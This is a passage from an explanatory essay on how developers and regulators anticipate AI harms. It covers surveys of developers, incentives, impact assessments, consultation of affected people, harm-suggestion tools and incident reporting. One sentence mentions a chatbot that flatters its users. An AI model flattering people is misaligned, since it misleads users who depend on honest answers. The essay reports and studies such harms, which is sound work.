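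*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the organisation that uses a system. A supplier may keep it confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from a combination of parts, and so might not appear until somebody uses the whole system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that people who feel responsible only for the part they control may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

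### Developers who build on other people's models

Gao and colleagues studied developers in the middle of that chain, who build software on existing models. They interviewed 16 and surveyed 86 more.

In the survey, 87% of developers rated addressing malicious use of their software as very or extremely important, and 81% said the same about irresponsible or unintended use. But in the interviews, where people had to think of the risks themselves, only 5 of the 16 raised malicious use, while 13 raised harmful or biased output. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers are more likely to recognise misuse as a serious problem when asked about it than to think of it themselves.

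The developers also tended to look for problems late. Testing for failures came up in 14 interviews, although some of the tests consisted of trying a few random questions. Only 3 of the 16 described working out at the start who would use the software and what would be sensitive for those users. In the survey, the least common practice covered was collecting users' feedback about failures, which about 13% never did.

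Poor documentation and a shortage of staff scored highest among the obstacles. The result for documentation fits the model cards, since about 98% of those Rao and colleagues collected listed no risks. Some developers rely on a supplier's reputation instead. One said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

Only 13 of the 667 Hugging Face users contacted for the study gave interviews, and they may have been the ones most interested in safety. When interviewees brought up indirect harms such as carbon emissions, the interviewers steered them back to immediate technical failures. The interviews therefore can't show whether developers think about harms that build up across many uses.

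### Missing information and missing incentives

In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews points out that people often treat a failure to anticipate harm as a moral lapse, when it may be a matter of competence or incentives. He also distinguishes unintended harm from unexpected harm. For example, a doctor who prescribes a painkiller doesn't intend to make the patient drowsy, but expects it and tells her not to drive.

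One way to tell whether a company lacked information or incentive is to see what it does once it has the information. The maker of the hospital algorithm helped to look for a better target once it knew of the bias, so a lack of information had probably been a large part of the problem. X had millions of sexualised images on its servers and first responded by limiting the feature to paying customers, so more information would have made little difference.

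The distinction is not sharp, because companies decide how much to find out. The company that made the hospital algorithm could have found the bias on its own, but its customers gave it little reason to look.

Suppose a check costs a company $50,000 and has a 2% chance of revealing a fault that would do $10 million of damage. The check is worth $200,000 to society on average. If only $1 million of the damage would fall on the company, through lost customers and legal claims, the check is worth $20,000 to the company, which will probably skip it. Telling its managers about the 2% doesn't help, because they may have already used that figure when they decided. They would change their minds if the company had to pay for all the damage.

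Better model cards would help the insurer in the earlier example, who would have wanted to know about the missing elderly speakers. Model cards would do little about pricing software that makes money for its users by weakening competition, because the problem there is incentives and not missing information. Confidentiality involves both problems, since a supplier who fears embarrassment or imitation has an incentive to keep others uninformed.

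In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) accept that careful anticipation takes time and money that competing companies may not want to spend. They suggest rewarding companies for reducing harm, or holding them liable if they have not looked for it properly. They also want legal protection for employees who report risks.

### Do attempts to look further ahead work?

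Developers now have many methods for thinking of more harms, but a longer list is not necessarily better. Suppose a team lists 20 possible harms, of which 4 later happen, and a tool lists 200, of which 6 happen. The tool found more real harms, but if the team only has time to investigate 20 of the tool's suggestions, picked at random, it would cover 0.6 real harms on average, compared with 4 from its own list. A fair test therefore has to count false alarms as well as hits, and the developer has to write the list before the harms occur.

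By that standard, most methods have little evidence behind them. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of rare chatbot failures, but STPA, the hazard analysis discussed in connection with Waymo's taxis, still lacks such a test for AI.

#### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, an organisation studies the likely effects of a system before using it, ideally with the people it would affect. The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment in some cases. Hoffmann recommends impact assessments for harm from systems that work as intended, but she doesn't test whether they predict that harm. The NeurIPS statements were a much smaller exercise of the same kind, and they show that people can meet a requirement to discuss harm without learning much.

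In what they call a preliminary assessment, Saxena and colleagues tried their method for spotting flawed AI projects on six case studies. The assessment gives some idea of how a team might use the method, but it isn't a forecast of unknown harms.

Katzman and colleagues object to judging anticipation by its accuracy, because a team that foresees a harm and prevents it has succeeded even though its prediction turns out to be false. This is a beneficial case of Merton's fifth reason, that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Katzman and colleagues would instead ask whether the team involved the right people, acted on what it found and prepared for harm it could not prevent. They suggest that regulators use such standards to decide whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable.

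When a predicted harm doesn't occur, the prediction may have been wrong or precautions may have worked, so a single prediction is hard to judge by its outcome. But if a regulator checks only the assessment process, a company could complete every step without preventing any harm. Researchers could still compare results across many projects, for example by randomly choosing half of them for a thorough assessment and counting serious harms in both halves over the next two years. They could also check how often harm followed when teams wrote down a risk but did nothing about it, since no precautions would have affected those outcomes. The assessments discussed here have not yet been tested in either way.

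#### Asking affected people

People outside a company often know things that its engineers don't. Katzman and colleagues imagine an American government agency that offers veterans a mental health chatbot while they wait for a counsellor. Veterans in the planning group might warn that the agency could later cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut in-person appointments. An engineer who tests only the chatbot's replies would be unlikely to think of that.

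In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) made this kind of consultation more systematic. They wrote short scenarios in which a biased AI system affects a particular person, such as a patient or a job applicant, and asked people and a language model which harms might follow. The answers differed between medical diagnosis and hiring, and between the roles people have in each. The study did not compare these answers with harm to real patients or applicants.

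The best support for listening to affected people comes from cases where they noticed harm early. Residents in Arkansas knew they had lost hours of care long before anyone found the mistakes in the software. But they noticed only after the harm had begun, and only because the loss was easy to see. A workshop of job applicants could hardly have revealed that different employers' models would reject the same people. Satisfied users of a flattering chatbot might well have asked for more flattery.

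#### Tools that suggest harms

Several tools are meant to prompt developers to consider possible harms while they work. Farsight, from researchers at Google, shows developers news reports of incidents related to the product they are building. AHA! combines suggestions from language models and paid participants, and RiskRAG draws on other developers' model cards and the AI Incident Database. The difference between Gao and colleagues' interviews and their survey gives some reason to think that prompts help, since people readily rated misuse as important once it was mentioned.

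Rao and colleagues recommend such tools, but they don't report how many of the suggested harms later happened. A tool that draws on recorded incidents will also tend to miss harms that the record leaves out. It could probably have warned xAI about people being undressed in photographs, but it would have been less likely to warn Chicago about slower responses to emergency calls. Katzman and colleagues report that Farsight's users wanted advice on what to do about the risks, not only a list of them.

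#### Mandatory incident reporting

If a law required companies to report incidents, the reports would mainly cover harm that had already happened, though they could help the next developer avoid repeating it. Hoffmann considers such a law a priority because public reports leave out too much. In 48 of the 200 incidents she examined, she could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. The two problems call for different remedies, and a company's own report could show which one had occurred.

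Hoffmann does not test whether mandatory reporting reduces harm. A law that required only a count of incidents could also punish the wrong companies. Suppose two firms each have 100 serious incidents a year, but one finds 80 of them and the other finds 10. The more careful firm would look eight times as dangerous. To compare the counts, regulators would need to know how each firm searches for incidents and how many people use its product.

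Even complete reports of separate events would miss much of the harm from interaction and aggregation. Chicago's police could have reported every false gunshot alert without mentioning officers' late arrivals at other calls. To cover these effects, a reporting law would also have to require regular figures on the people around a system, such as response times across a city or the share of applicants whom every employer rejects. Someone would have to choose those figures in advance, but could do so without knowing exactly what harm to expect.
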